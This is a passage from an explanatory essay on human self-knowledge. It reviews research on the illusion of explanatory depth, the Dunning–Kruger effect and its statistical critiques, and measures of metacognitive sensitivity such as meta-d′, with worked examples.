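Cash and Oppenheimer asked people how confident they were in the weights they had just reported. The average ratings were high, at around 80, and people who were more confident than others on one day tended to be more confident on the next. But Cash and Oppenheimer don't report whether the more confident people were more accurate. The wording of an explanation doesn't help much in judging whether it is accurate. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues used word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning to compare people's reasons for real and swapped choices, and found very few differences.

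The usual comparison is therefore between how accurate people's explanations are and how well people judge something else, such as their answers to quiz questions. A fair comparison would ask people to rate their confidence in each explanation and test whether they gave higher ratings to the more accurate ones. Without that test, we can't tell whether people judge their explanations as well as they judge their answers, or much worse.

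### Attended reasons and unnoticed influences

The older failures and the newer successes involve different kinds of causes. Morris's participants saw the size of each home and considered it when choosing. In the older studies, a stocking's position on the table or a word pair learned earlier could affect an answer without anyone considering it. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they attend to, although the accurate reports came after the choices, when Ericsson and Simon expected problems. Repetition may have helped, since a person who favours size a hundred times has many chances to notice it. Russo's students also remembered later steps better than early ones in the addition and gamble tasks, so people may remember a general impression after forgetting the details.

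Both findings could be true of the same person making the same choice. She might know that size mattered most to her but not that she slightly favoured the home on the left. Morris and colleagues varied the positions of the homes at random and asked only about the nine attributes, so they didn't test whether people could judge the influence of position.

Their questionnaire also listed the possible reasons, which made the task easier than answering a friend who asks why. Participants first described their choices in their own words, but Morris and colleagues didn't analyse those descriptions. Outside the laboratory, few choices come with a table of attributes. People may also be less aware of their reasons, or less willing to admit them, when prejudice affects how they choose between other people.

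Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues that change how people weigh the attributes, then asking people what changed. If accurate reporting depends on attention, people should still report correctly that they cared about size, but fail to report the effect of a cue they never noticed.

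## Overrating how well one can explain how things work

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people tend to overrate how well they understand the way things work, and they named this error the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who rates her understanding of locks is reporting on her own mind, as she is when she explains why she chose a home, whereas an explanation of how a lock works describes the lock.

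Rozenblit and Keil's experiments test people's ratings of how well they understand something by asking them to explain it. The rating is the report that may be false, whereas in a self-explanation it is the explanation. A person who claims to understand locks well, but can't say what happens inside one when the key turns, has found evidence against her own rating. Her rating is broader than confidence in a single answer but narrower than a judgment of her ability in a whole field.

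### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a paper on memory and the illusion, describes the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. A 7 means having the equivalent of a perfectly detailed blueprint in one's head, and a 1 means having only a vague image, according to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* Participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next, and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave further ratings.

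Suppose a participant rates her understanding of a cylinder lock, the ordinary kind on a front door, at 5. She writes that the key goes in, turns the cylinder and draws back the bolt. To connect these steps, she has to explain why the wrong key won't turn. The ridges on the right key lift a row of spring-loaded pins to the exact height that lets the cylinder turn. If she doesn't know about the pins, she gets stuck and may lower her rating to 3. Asking her how to open the lock without its key would expose the same gap.

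People rated their own understanding lower after they tried to explain how things work. Rozenblit and Keil's first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post about their paper, says the effect recurred outside that group. Rozenblit and Keil also warned people in advance that they would be tested. According to Skeptophilia, the warning made the drop smaller but didn't remove it, so careless or boastful first ratings are probably only part of the cause. *Understanding, fast and shallow* says researchers have also found the illusion in children and experts.

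The drop is an indirect measure of error, because it compares two ratings by the same person rather than a rating with a score. If the participant's knowledge of locks stayed the same, her ratings of 5 and 3 can't both be right by the same standard, but the drop alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The expert's explanation and the question about the mechanism help by giving her something other than her own opinion to judge her knowledge against.

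### Why people judge facts and recipes better

To test whether people simply overrate everything they know, Rozenblit and Keil repeated the task with national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. Ratings fell much less for these than for how things work, or not at all. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as much more accurate about facts, stories and procedures than about how things work.

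Rozenblit and Keil suggest several reasons for the difference. One is that people can mistake a high-level grasp of something for knowledge of its details. Our participant does know that a lock keeps out anyone without the right key, but this is knowledge of what the lock does rather than how it does it. The English question "How does this work?" can mean either. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. She wants to know which buttons to press and has no interest in radio waves.

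People may also mistake details they can see in an object for details they know. Someone holding a zip can watch the slider push the teeth together, and may think she knows how it works until she has to explain it from memory. People may also focus on the visible parts of a device and forget that it has hidden ones.

An explanation of how something works also has no clear end point. Someone asked for Australia's capital has finished once she names Canberra, and if no name comes to mind, she knows she can't answer. A recipe ends when the pasta is on the plate. An explanation of a lock could stop at the pins, or go on to the springs and the metal they are made of. Without an agreed stopping place, a person can't easily check in advance whether she could explain enough. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that causal explanations are always incomplete, because a complete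 one would require knowledge of every variable and condition in the system. By that standard, nobody's understanding of anything would merit a rating of 7, so the size of the illusion depends partly on how much detail each rating is taken to require.

*Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) argues that people get by with a rough framework of how things work because they can judge and rely on the knowledge of others. For example, most people don't need to know how the pins in a lock work because they can call a locksmith. But people may mistake access to knowledge for having it. *You Understand, So I Understand*, a 2025 study of expert testimony, found that people rated their own understanding of a piece of science at 3.11 on average when told that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when told that scientists did not. Their ratings of how well they could explain it rose by a similar amount. However,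 so did their belief that the thing described existed, so the expert testimony may have made the whole account more convincing instead of specifically inflating people's sense of what they knew. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get.

### Explaining government policies

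*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) applied the procedure to six policies, including a flat tax and a trading system for carbon emissions. In the study, 198 Americans rated how well they understood each policy and then explained two of them. Their average rating for the explained policies fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on the seven-point scale. This drop was modest, at a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's ratings vary. Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), by contrast, calls the drop in Rozenblit and Keil's studies dramatic.

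Fernbach and his colleagues also expected people to take less extreme positions once they saw how little they understood. They measured extremity as the distance between a person's position and the middle of the scale, which could range from 0 to 3. Average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 after people explained the policies. Some may have felt obliged to soften their views after writing a poor explanation, so a separate group stated their positions only after explaining the policies. Their average extremity was 1.19.

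In a second experiment, with 112 people, some participants explained how a policy worked and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Explaining a flat tax requires tracing how a single rate would change what different people pay and what the government collects, while a reason for supporting it can be simply that everyone should pay the same rate. Ratings of understanding fell less among those who gave reasons than among those who gave explanations, and the positions of those who gave reasons didn't change. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that reasons can come from values, hearsay or general principles and don't require much knowledge. This may also help explain why people in the choice-blindness experiments could justify a choice they hadn't made without noticing a problem. A reason for liking a face can be a single feature, so people can give one without working through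 steps they might be unable to explain.

In the third experiment, 92 people could keep a 20-cent bonus, turn it down or donate it to a political group concerned with the policy. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had explained how the policy would work were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

Later studies replicated the drop in reported understanding much better than the political effects. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the study, both marked as failed. In the earlier one, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but none of the key effects on their political views or behaviour was statistically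 significant. Walker and colleagues (2023) also found that exposing the illusion did not reduce extremism.

Sloman and Vives (2022) found a more limited effect. Explaining an issue lowered people's sense of how well they understood it and made their views less extreme when they judged the issue by its consequences, but not when their views rested on values they refused to trade off. A person who opposes a policy on principle may admit that she can't explain how it works, yet see no reason to change her mind.

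### Other reasons for a lower second rating

People might rate themselves lower the second time without having noticed any gap in their knowledge. They may have had longer to think, or they may assume that an experimenter who repeats a question wants a different answer. They may also interpret the scale more strictly. If our participant first took "understand" to mean that she could use a lock, and later took it to mean that she could describe the pins, she was rating two different abilities when she gave the 5 and the 3.

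In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Meyers, Gretton and colleagues tested these possibilities by asking people to re-rate things they hadn't explained. In the first of three experiments, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the other five devices as well. Someone who had struggled to explain a zip now rated her understanding of speedometers lower, although she had learned nothing new about them.

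The 327 people in the second experiment were told from the start that understanding meant being able to explain the causal chain. One group typed a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and its ratings also fell, by about half as much as in the groups that gave explanations. The third experiment, with 264 people, covered devices as well as snow, earthquakes and economic policy, and produced the same general pattern. Re-rating alone therefore accounts for part of the drop, and studies without a comparison group probably overstate the illusion. Meyers and colleagues describe the drop from re-rating as very small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation, and note that comparison groups in earlier studies usually showed no drop.

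There is only weak evidence that explaining a device lowers people's ratings of how well they understand it more than copying text does. In the second experiment this difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), and only with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The result for the unexplained devices was much clearer, partly because each person rated five of them, which made the averages less noisy. In both of the later experiments, the unequal group sizes also suggest that more people dropped out when they had to write an explanation, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

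Ratings still dropped when the instructions were clearer, which is evidence that people weren't merely changing how they read the scale. But people can read that they must explain a causal chain and still not realise how much that requires until they try. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* compared questions about whole devices with questions about their parts, and found that people claim less understanding when the wording directs them to the mechanism. Some apparent overrating may therefore be a reasonable answer to a vague question.

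In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards, but rated everything else lower. The same happened with snow. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people only became stricter in their ratings. That should also have lowered their rating of the thing they explained, unless explaining it had gone well enough to make up the difference. Meyers and colleagues also cite this pattern against the idea that participants adjusted all their ratings to please the experimenter.

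It is still unclear whether any hard task would have the same effect. Copying a paragraph takes little thought, so the comparison group didn't experience failure. Fernbach's participants who were asked to list reasons come closer to a fair test, and the small fall in their ratings came from those who couldn't think of any. This suggests that failing can lower ratings, whatever the task. A better test would be to give one group a difficult task that involves no explaining, such as hard anagrams, and see whether their ratings of how well they understand zips and locks fall as far.

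Meyers and colleagues offer two interpretations of why failing to explain one topic lowers people's ratings for others. People may hold a separate illusion about each topic but treat one failure as a sign that they know less in general. Alternatively, the illusion may be ordinary overconfidence, which one failure reduces for every topic. The much smaller drop for facts and procedures favours the first interpretation, since it suggests that some knowledge is immune. On either interpretation, people can't be lowering their rating for speedometers because they found a gap in their knowledge of speedometers.

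### Testing understanding by prediction

Researchers can avoid the problem of the second rating by comparing people's ratings with their actual performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (Kang et al., 2026) asked people to predict the output of a program that judges the sentiment of sentences, and to rate how predictable the program was. When the researchers added noise to the program's estimates of how positive or negative each word was, people's predictions became less accurate, but their ratings stayed the same.

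Kang and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, though they haven't tested this directly. Their participants could judge the sentiment of each sentence themselves. Someone who reads that a meal was wonderful knows at once that the sentence is positive, and she may feel she also knows how the program determines this.

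## Rating and ranking one's own ability

The student who ranked herself in the "top quarter" of her geography class needed a fair sample of her own work, a standard for being good at geography, and some idea of how her classmates do. She could be wrong about any of these. She may remember last term's best mark and forget the worst, and her friends may have praised her out of kindness. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, add that people can pick a flattering standard for a broad ability, for example by judging athleticism by the sports they play well. Similarly, someone who knows every capital but can't explain a monsoon can judge geography by knowledge of capitals. The student has the least evidence about her classmates, because she never sees their papers.

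### How closely self-ratings follow performance

Zell and Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or the judgments of teachers and supervisors. The average correlation was 0.29. The correlations ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling whether someone is lying, to 0.63 for competence in a language. For intelligence, the correlation was 0.33.

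A correlation of 0.29 is weak. If we picked two people at random and bet that the one with the higher self-rating would perform better, we would win about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, assuming that ratings and performance both follow a bell curve. We would win 53% of the time for nonverbal skills and 72% for language. Zell and Krizan attribute the difference to feedback. Someone speaking a foreign language soon finds out whether people understand her, but someone who thinks she can spot liars rarely learns who was lying.

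They also compared different kinds of ratings and tasks:

| Comparison | Average correlations |
|---|---|
| Rating a specific skill or a broad ability | 0.28 and 0.18 |
| Objective test or another person's judgment | 0.30 and 0.22 |
| Familiar or unfamiliar task | 0.32 and 0.26 |
| Simple or highly complex task | 0.32 and 0.20 |
| Rating after or before the task | 0.29 and 0.27 |

Each average comes from two to seven meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan didn't test whether the differences between the averages could be due to chance. The last row is surprising because someone who has just taken a test should know more about how she did. Zell and Krizan suggest that people who think they are good at something find the test easier, even when they score no better than others.

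Self-ratings correlate weakly with measured ability partly because the measurements are noisy. Correcting for the estimated noise raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35 in the ten meta-analyses that reported both figures. Even after the correction, people know their own ability only moderately well.

Zell and Krizan couldn't separate studies that asked people to compare themselves with others from studies that asked for a plain rating, so their correlation of 0.29 isn't an estimate for self-rankings alone. A correlation also can't show whether people rate themselves too high.

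### Better than average

People usually rank themselves too high, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) cites examples from high-school students rating their leadership, managers comparing themselves with the typical manager, and football players judging their grasp of the game. A majority can be better than the mean if a few people do very badly, but true percentile ranks always average about 50. If a group's members place themselves at the 66th percentile on average, some of them must be overestimating their rank.

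Kruger and Dunning accept several of other psychologists' explanations for why people overrate themselves. People like to think well of themselves, remember their successes and define an ability by what they happen to do well. They also tend to overlook how good others are, though this last habit can also lead them to underrate themselves. Most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. If they show any bias on such tasks, they rate themselves below their peers, apparently without considering that their peers can't do them either.

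### The unskilled and the unaware

Kruger and Dunning proposed that the better-than-average effect is partly explained by a failure of metacognition among people who perform badly. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and won't notice the mistakes, because noticing them takes the same knowledge. Since people generally choose the answer that seems best to them, she will assume that she did well. Kruger and Dunning call this a dual burden, and the pattern they found is now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

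They tested Cornell undergraduates in four studies. In the first, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a panel of professional comedians. The second study used law-school reasoning questions, the third grammar questions, and the fourth logic problems about cards. Students then estimated their percentile among their peers and, in all but the first study, the number of questions they had got right. The table gives the averages for the lowest-scoring quarter.

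| Test | Students in study | Actual percentile | Percentile claimed for ability | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Reasoning | 45 | 12th | 68th | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13th | 55th | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

These averages come from groups of only 11 to 37 students, but other researchers have found the same pattern many times. In *Unskilled and unaware*, a study of 653 students taking a college exam, the bottom quarter scored 46.8 on average but estimated 71.0.

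In these studies, the best students rated themselves higher than the worst did, contrary to the popular version of the effect. In the reasoning study, the top quarter put their ability at the 74th percentile and the bottom quarter at the 68th. The top quarter had actually scored at the 86th percentile, so they ranked themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning think this was because they overestimated everyone else. In the grammar study, the top quarter estimated their own scores almost exactly (16.9, against an actual 16.4) but still ranked themselves too low in the class.

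Several weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited the best and worst grammar students back to mark five of their classmates' tests. The marks the best students gave correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the worst students. After seeing the other tests, the best students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the worst students didn't lower theirs, even though they had read better answers than their own.

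The fourth study tried to improve students' skill at logic problems. A typical problem shows four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and asks which ones a person must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule. After the students estimated their scores, half spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems. Among the bottom quarter, those who were trained lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who did an unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

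This is good evidence that people need to understand the card problems to see that they got them wrong, but weaker evidence about ordinary tests. The training came close to giving students an answer key, and these problems have a wrong answer that feels right. When untrained students in the bottom quarter marked their own answers as right or wrong, they were correct about only 3.5 of the 10, which is worse than chance.

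Kruger and Dunning expect the effect in skills that consist mostly of knowledge, such as grammar or logic, but not in every skill. A basketball coach, for example, can understand the game thoroughly and still know that he can't dunk.

### What an imperfect correlation predicts

*Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), a statistics blog post, points out that critics have objected since 2002 that the same pattern could appear even if poor performers were no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. The objection relies on regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other.

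We can work this out with Zell and Krizan's correlation. On a bell curve, the lowest quarter of scores averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, which is about the 10th percentile. The predicted self-rating for this group is the correlation multiplied by its distance from the mean:

0.29 × (−1.27) = −0.37

That corresponds to about the 36th percentile. By the same calculation, the top quarter rates itself at +0.37, or about the 64th percentile. So far the errors are the same size at both ends. Now suppose that everyone also overrates herself by half a standard deviation, as the better-than-average effect suggests:

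−0.37 + 0.50 = +0.13

+0.37 + 0.50 = +0.87

In this calculation, students in the bottom quarter place themselves at about the 55th percentile, which is about 45 points too high. Those in the top quarter place themselves at about the 81st, only 9 points too low. The errors differ this much even though all the students have the same bias and the same ability to judge themselves.

Kruger and Dunning had anticipated the objection about regression. They replied that regression alone should make the top and bottom quarters equally inaccurate, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as inaccurate as the top. This rules out regression as the only cause, but not regression combined with a bias that everyone shares. Gaze (2023), a mathematician, goes further and says the original study showed only that most people think they are better than average.

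The fit improves if we allow for people's reluctance to use the ends of the scale. In a large replication of the grammar study, claimed percentiles had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 29 for true percentiles. With that narrower spread, a correlation of 0.29 and an average claim of the 66th percentile, the bottom quarter should claim about the 58th percentile and the top quarter about the 74th, which is very close to what Kruger and Dunning's students claimed.

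Poor performers may still not know how poor they are. If nobody in the class had any self-knowledge and everyone wrote "66th percentile", the bottom quarter would be furthest off only because their actual ranks are furthest from 66. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, says that the misjudgments are real whatever produces them. Among over 1,100 medical students, those with a D+ or lower had expected a B− on average. Such misjudgments matter for their future patients whether the cause is a special deficit or a weak correlation. But the cause matters for the dual-burden theory, because it claims that people with less skill are worse judges of themselves, and the quarter averages can't show that.

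### Looking for a further deficit

One way to test the theory is to remove the effect of luck. A student who has a bad morning scores below her ability, which can put her in the bottom quarter and make a sensible estimate look inflated. Dunning cites a study by Feld and colleagues (2017) that avoids this problem by grouping economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then checking how well they judged a new exam. Weaker students still overestimated themselves, though somewhat less. Dunning adds that the overestimation also remains after statistical corrections for unreliable tests. These results show that bad luck isn't the whole explanation, but it's still possible that people of all abilities judge themselves equally poorly and share a bias.

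Chris Dawson and David de Meza reach the opposite conclusion in a study that the University of Bath announced. When they allowed for randomness in both scores and estimates in large replication datasets, they found that the most able people were the most overconfident. This requires estimates to rise by more than one point for each extra point of true ability. In Kruger and Dunning's grammar study, the top quarter scored 7.2 points more than the bottom quarter but estimated only 4 points more, so the pattern would reverse only if luck accounted for nearly half of the difference in scores. Luck couldn't reverse the pattern in their reasoning study, because the bottom quarter's average estimate was slightly higher than the top quarter's. But that study was very small, and both calculations concern scores rather than ranks.

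Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) looked for two signs that less able people are worse judges of their own ability, neither of which regression or a shared bias would produce: self-ratings that scatter more widely around the trend among less able people, and a trend that is flatter at the low end. Among 929 people who took an intelligence test, the errors were about equally large at every level of ability. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result probably came from the way Gignac and Zajenkowski converted answers about comparative intelligence into IQ points. They spaced the answers evenly, but IQ follows a bell curve, so equal steps in rank aren't equal steps in IQ. Going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 4 points, and from the 85th to the 95th about 9.

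Gignac's later paper, *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2024), is less absolute. It describes a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population". Clearer Thinking, a group that found the effect in its own data, takes that segment to mean people with very low IQ scores. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, applied Gignac and Zajenkowski's approach to a nationally representative British birth cohort and found that self-assessments followed ability less closely at lower levels. They measured ability with 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, so one bad test day would have little effect on the measure.

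The most detailed test comes from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They repeated the grammar and reasoning studies online with about 3,500 people each and compared two explanations of how people estimate their scores. Both assume that a person combines her impression of each answer with what she expected beforehand. She may be wrong about whether an answer is right, and ε is the probability of this mistake. If she gets a share p of the questions right, the share she will think she got right is

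(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If the chance of misjudging an answer, ε, is 0.4, someone who gets 25% right will think she got 45% right, and someone who gets 90% right will think she got 58% right. Both estimates then move further towards what each person expected beforehand. So weak performers overestimate their scores and strong performers underestimate theirs, even though both are equally likely to misjudge an answer.

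The second explanation lets ε fall as the score rises, as the dual-burden theory predicts. For grammar, the best-fitting ε is 0.45 for someone who gets everything wrong and 0.35 for someone who gets everything right. For reasoning, it falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Jansen and colleagues found that this version fitted both datasets better, and with thousands of participants the statistical evidence was strong. But it reduced the squared errors in predicting people's estimates by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for reasoning, so most of the pattern can be explained without assuming a special deficit in low scorers.

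Random guessing might explain even this small difference. Someone who guesses on 20 questions with five options each gets 4 right on average, but could easily get 2 or 6. People with those scores may not differ in skill, so we shouldn't expect their estimates to differ. Guessing would then flatten the trend among the lowest scorers even if no one had poor metacognition, though Jansen and colleagues did include guessing in their model.

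Dunning also offers evidence that doesn't depend on ranks. Of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment, and only three of them realised it before watching a video of themselves. But most of the class passed, so a student with no insight into her own performance would do best to guess that she had passed. To know whether the students who failed were worse judges of their own performance than those who passed, we would also need the number who passed but thought they had failed.

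Outside grammar and logic, the results are mixed. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports that result for both absolute and comparative ratings, and Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, reports that people who know little about politics generally admit it. Dunning's later work may help explain the variation. He and his colleagues found the effect strongest where people hold a definite wrong theory. Asked what £100 grows to after 20 years at 5% compound interest, many people add £5 a year and confidently answer £200, when the right answer is £265. People without a theory are more likely to realise they don't know. The card problems are a similar case, since students in the bottom quarter got almost none right but thought they had solved more than half.

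Some studies test the theory with confidence ratings of single answers. *Skill and self-knowledge* found that poor performers based their judgments on less information about whether they were right, but used that information as well as others did, relative to their performance. In contrast, *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026) reports that low performers were highly confident in both right and wrong answers.

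### Why hard tests change the pattern

Don Moore and Paul Healy argued in 2008 that psychologists were using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, such as expecting a score of 32 out of 40 and getting 25. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, whether it is about one's score or the length of the Nile. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low relative to others, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse.

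Their explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose our student expects everyone, including herself, to get 28 of the 40 questions right. The exam turns out to be very hard, and everyone gets 16. She notices that she is struggling, so she lowers her own estimate to 20. She suspects that her classmates are struggling too, but her only evidence is her own experience, so she lowers her estimate for them less, to 24. She has overestimated her score by four points and ranked herself below average, even though everyone got the same score.

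On an easy exam where everyone gets 36, she might estimate 34 for herself and 31 for the others. This time she underestimates her own score but believes she did better than the class. She can make both errors without any wish to flatter herself, because she is guessing reasonably from better evidence about her own performance than about theirs.

*Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) points out that less able people find the same task harder. So if people overestimate their scores on hard tasks, weak students should overestimate theirs the most on any given test.

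The large replications only partly fit Moore and Healy's account. Jansen and colleagues' participants rated the reasoning test as harder than the grammar test, and they placed themselves lower on it, at the 52nd percentile on average instead of the 58th. But they overestimated their scores by less on the harder test (1.4 points) than on the easier one (2.3), whereas the account predicts more overestimation on harder tests. The two tests also differ in subject, which may matter more than a modest difference in difficulty. The results from Kruger and Dunning's card problems fit the account even less well. Students got fewer than half of the problems right, yet they overestimated their scores and placed themselves at the 61st percentile. They may not have noticed that the problems were hard, in which case they had no reason to lower their estimates of themselves.

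If an exam feels hard enough, the same arithmetic should make the best students, rather than the weakest, the worst judges of their own rank. With the correlation and spread used above, if students placed themselves at the 35th percentile on average, the bottom quarter would claim about the 27th percentile and the top quarter about the 43rd. The weakest students would then overestimate their rank by about 15 points, and the strongest would underestimate theirs by about 45.

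## Measuring whether confidence tracks accuracy

A student who rates every answer on a long test gives researchers enough data to measure her metacognitive sensitivity, however her classmates did.

Suppose the geography student answers 100 questions with two options each, such as whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. She marks her confidence in each answer as high or low, and gets 70 right.

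| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 49 | 9 | 84% |
| Low | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 70% |

If her ratings were unrelated to whether she was right, a gap this wide between the two levels would occur in fewer than one test in a thousand.

### Area, gamma and calibration

Psychologists call her choice of Canberra a type 1 judgment and her rating of that choice a type 2 judgment. Researchers usually show how well such ratings separate right answers from wrong ones with a type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. *HMeta-d*, a 2017 paper on statistical methods, explains how to draw one. For each confidence level, researchers calculate the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that got at least that rating, then plot the two shares against each other. The student marked 70% of her right answers high and 30% of her wrong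 ones, which gives a single point. Straight lines from that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph have an area of 0.70 beneath them. Random ratings would give 0.50 and perfect ones 1.

The area is also the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Of her 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs, the right answer has the higher rating in 1,029 and the lower rating in 189, and the other 882 are ties:

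(1,029 + 441) / 2,100 = 0.70

The Goodman–Kruskal gamma leaves out the ties and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as chance:

(1,029 − 189) / (1,029 + 189) = 0.69

An area of 0.70 is only two-fifths of the way from chance to perfection, while a gamma of 0.69 is more than two-thirds of the way, even though the two numbers are nearly equal. Gamma is further from chance because it leaves out all the pairs of answers that she gave the same rating on her two-level scale. An ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness, called phi, would be 0.37. So if one study reports 0.7 and another reports 0.37 using a different measure, it doesn't follow that the first group judged their answers better.

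To check her calibration, we need to attach numbers to her ratings. If "high" means 90% and "low" means 60%, her average confidence is 77.4%, which is 7.4 points too high. Her confidence is 5.5 points too high on the answers she rated "high" and 10 points too high on those she rated "low". So her sensitivity is well above chance, but she is also overconfident. If she had written 84% and 50% instead, her overconfidence would have disappeared, but the area and gamma would have stayed the same because they depend only on the order of the ratings.

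### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

Someone who does better on the test will usually get a larger area too, even if she is no better at judging her answers. Signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from noisy evidence, explains why. In this model, each question gives the student some evidence for one option or the other, and she chooses the option it favours. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence when the first option is correct and the average when the second is, in standard deviations of the noise. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, give the formula

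d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the student chooses the first option on 70% of the questions where it is correct (hits) and on 30% of those where it isn't (false alarms). Her d′ is then 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05.

An ideal rater would base her confidence on exactly the evidence that decided her answer, and rate it high when that evidence was strong enough. When she is guessing, she can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones because, as *How to measure metacognition* puts it, the right ones are flukes. As the task gets easier, strong evidence is less likely to point to the wrong answer. The table shows what the model predicts for ideal raters who give high confidence to 70% of their right answers.

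| Questions right | d′ | Wrong answers that an ideal rater marks high | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 70% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 47% | 0.61 |
| 84% | 2.00 | 24% | 0.73 |

The three raters' areas differ even though all three use their evidence equally well. *The future of metacognition research*, a 2024 review, recommends the area as a summary because a general tendency to give high ratings doesn't affect it, but warns that task performance does.

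Meta-d′ is the value of d′ at which an ideal rater would have produced the confidence ratings a person actually gave. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives their metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that their ratings are as informative as the model predicts for someone with that d′.

Suppose a second student also gets 70 right but has a ratio of 0.8. Her meta-d′ is 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84, so her confidence is as informative as an ideal rater's would be with 66% right. If she marks 49 of her right answers high, she will mark about 16 of her 30 wrong ones high. An ideal rater with her score would mark 14, and someone rating at random would mark 21. Ratios of 0.8 and 1 therefore differ by about two answers in a hundred, so researchers need long tests to detect the difference.

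Our first student gave high confidence ratings to only nine wrong answers, which is better than the ideal rater would do. Her meta-d′ is about 1.74 and her ratio is about 1.7. This is possible because the ideal rater uses only the evidence behind the answer, while a real person may remember more after answering.

The student could also get such a ratio without judging her individual answers. Suppose that 58 of the questions were about countries she had studied, and she got 49 of those right. She knew nothing about the countries in the other 42 questions and guessed half of those answers correctly. If she marked every answer about a familiar country high, she would produce the table at the start of this section. Anyone with her course outline could have assigned the same ratings, so neither a large area nor a high ratio is enough to show privileged access.

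### Weaknesses of the ratio

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six existing datasets, all from two-choice perception tasks. To check that the measures respond to real changes in sensitivity, Rahnev altered a few ratings by lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. Altering 2% of the ratings in one dataset lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

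He then compared people's results on harder and easier versions of the same task. The uncorrected measures, including the area, gamma and meta-d′, all rose steeply as the task got easier, by 1.3 to 3 standard deviations on average. The ratio fell slightly, by about 0.2. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it overcorrected more, with a drop of about 0.6. *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a 2021 study of simulated and real data, also found that the ratio still depends on task performance, though much less than the difference does.

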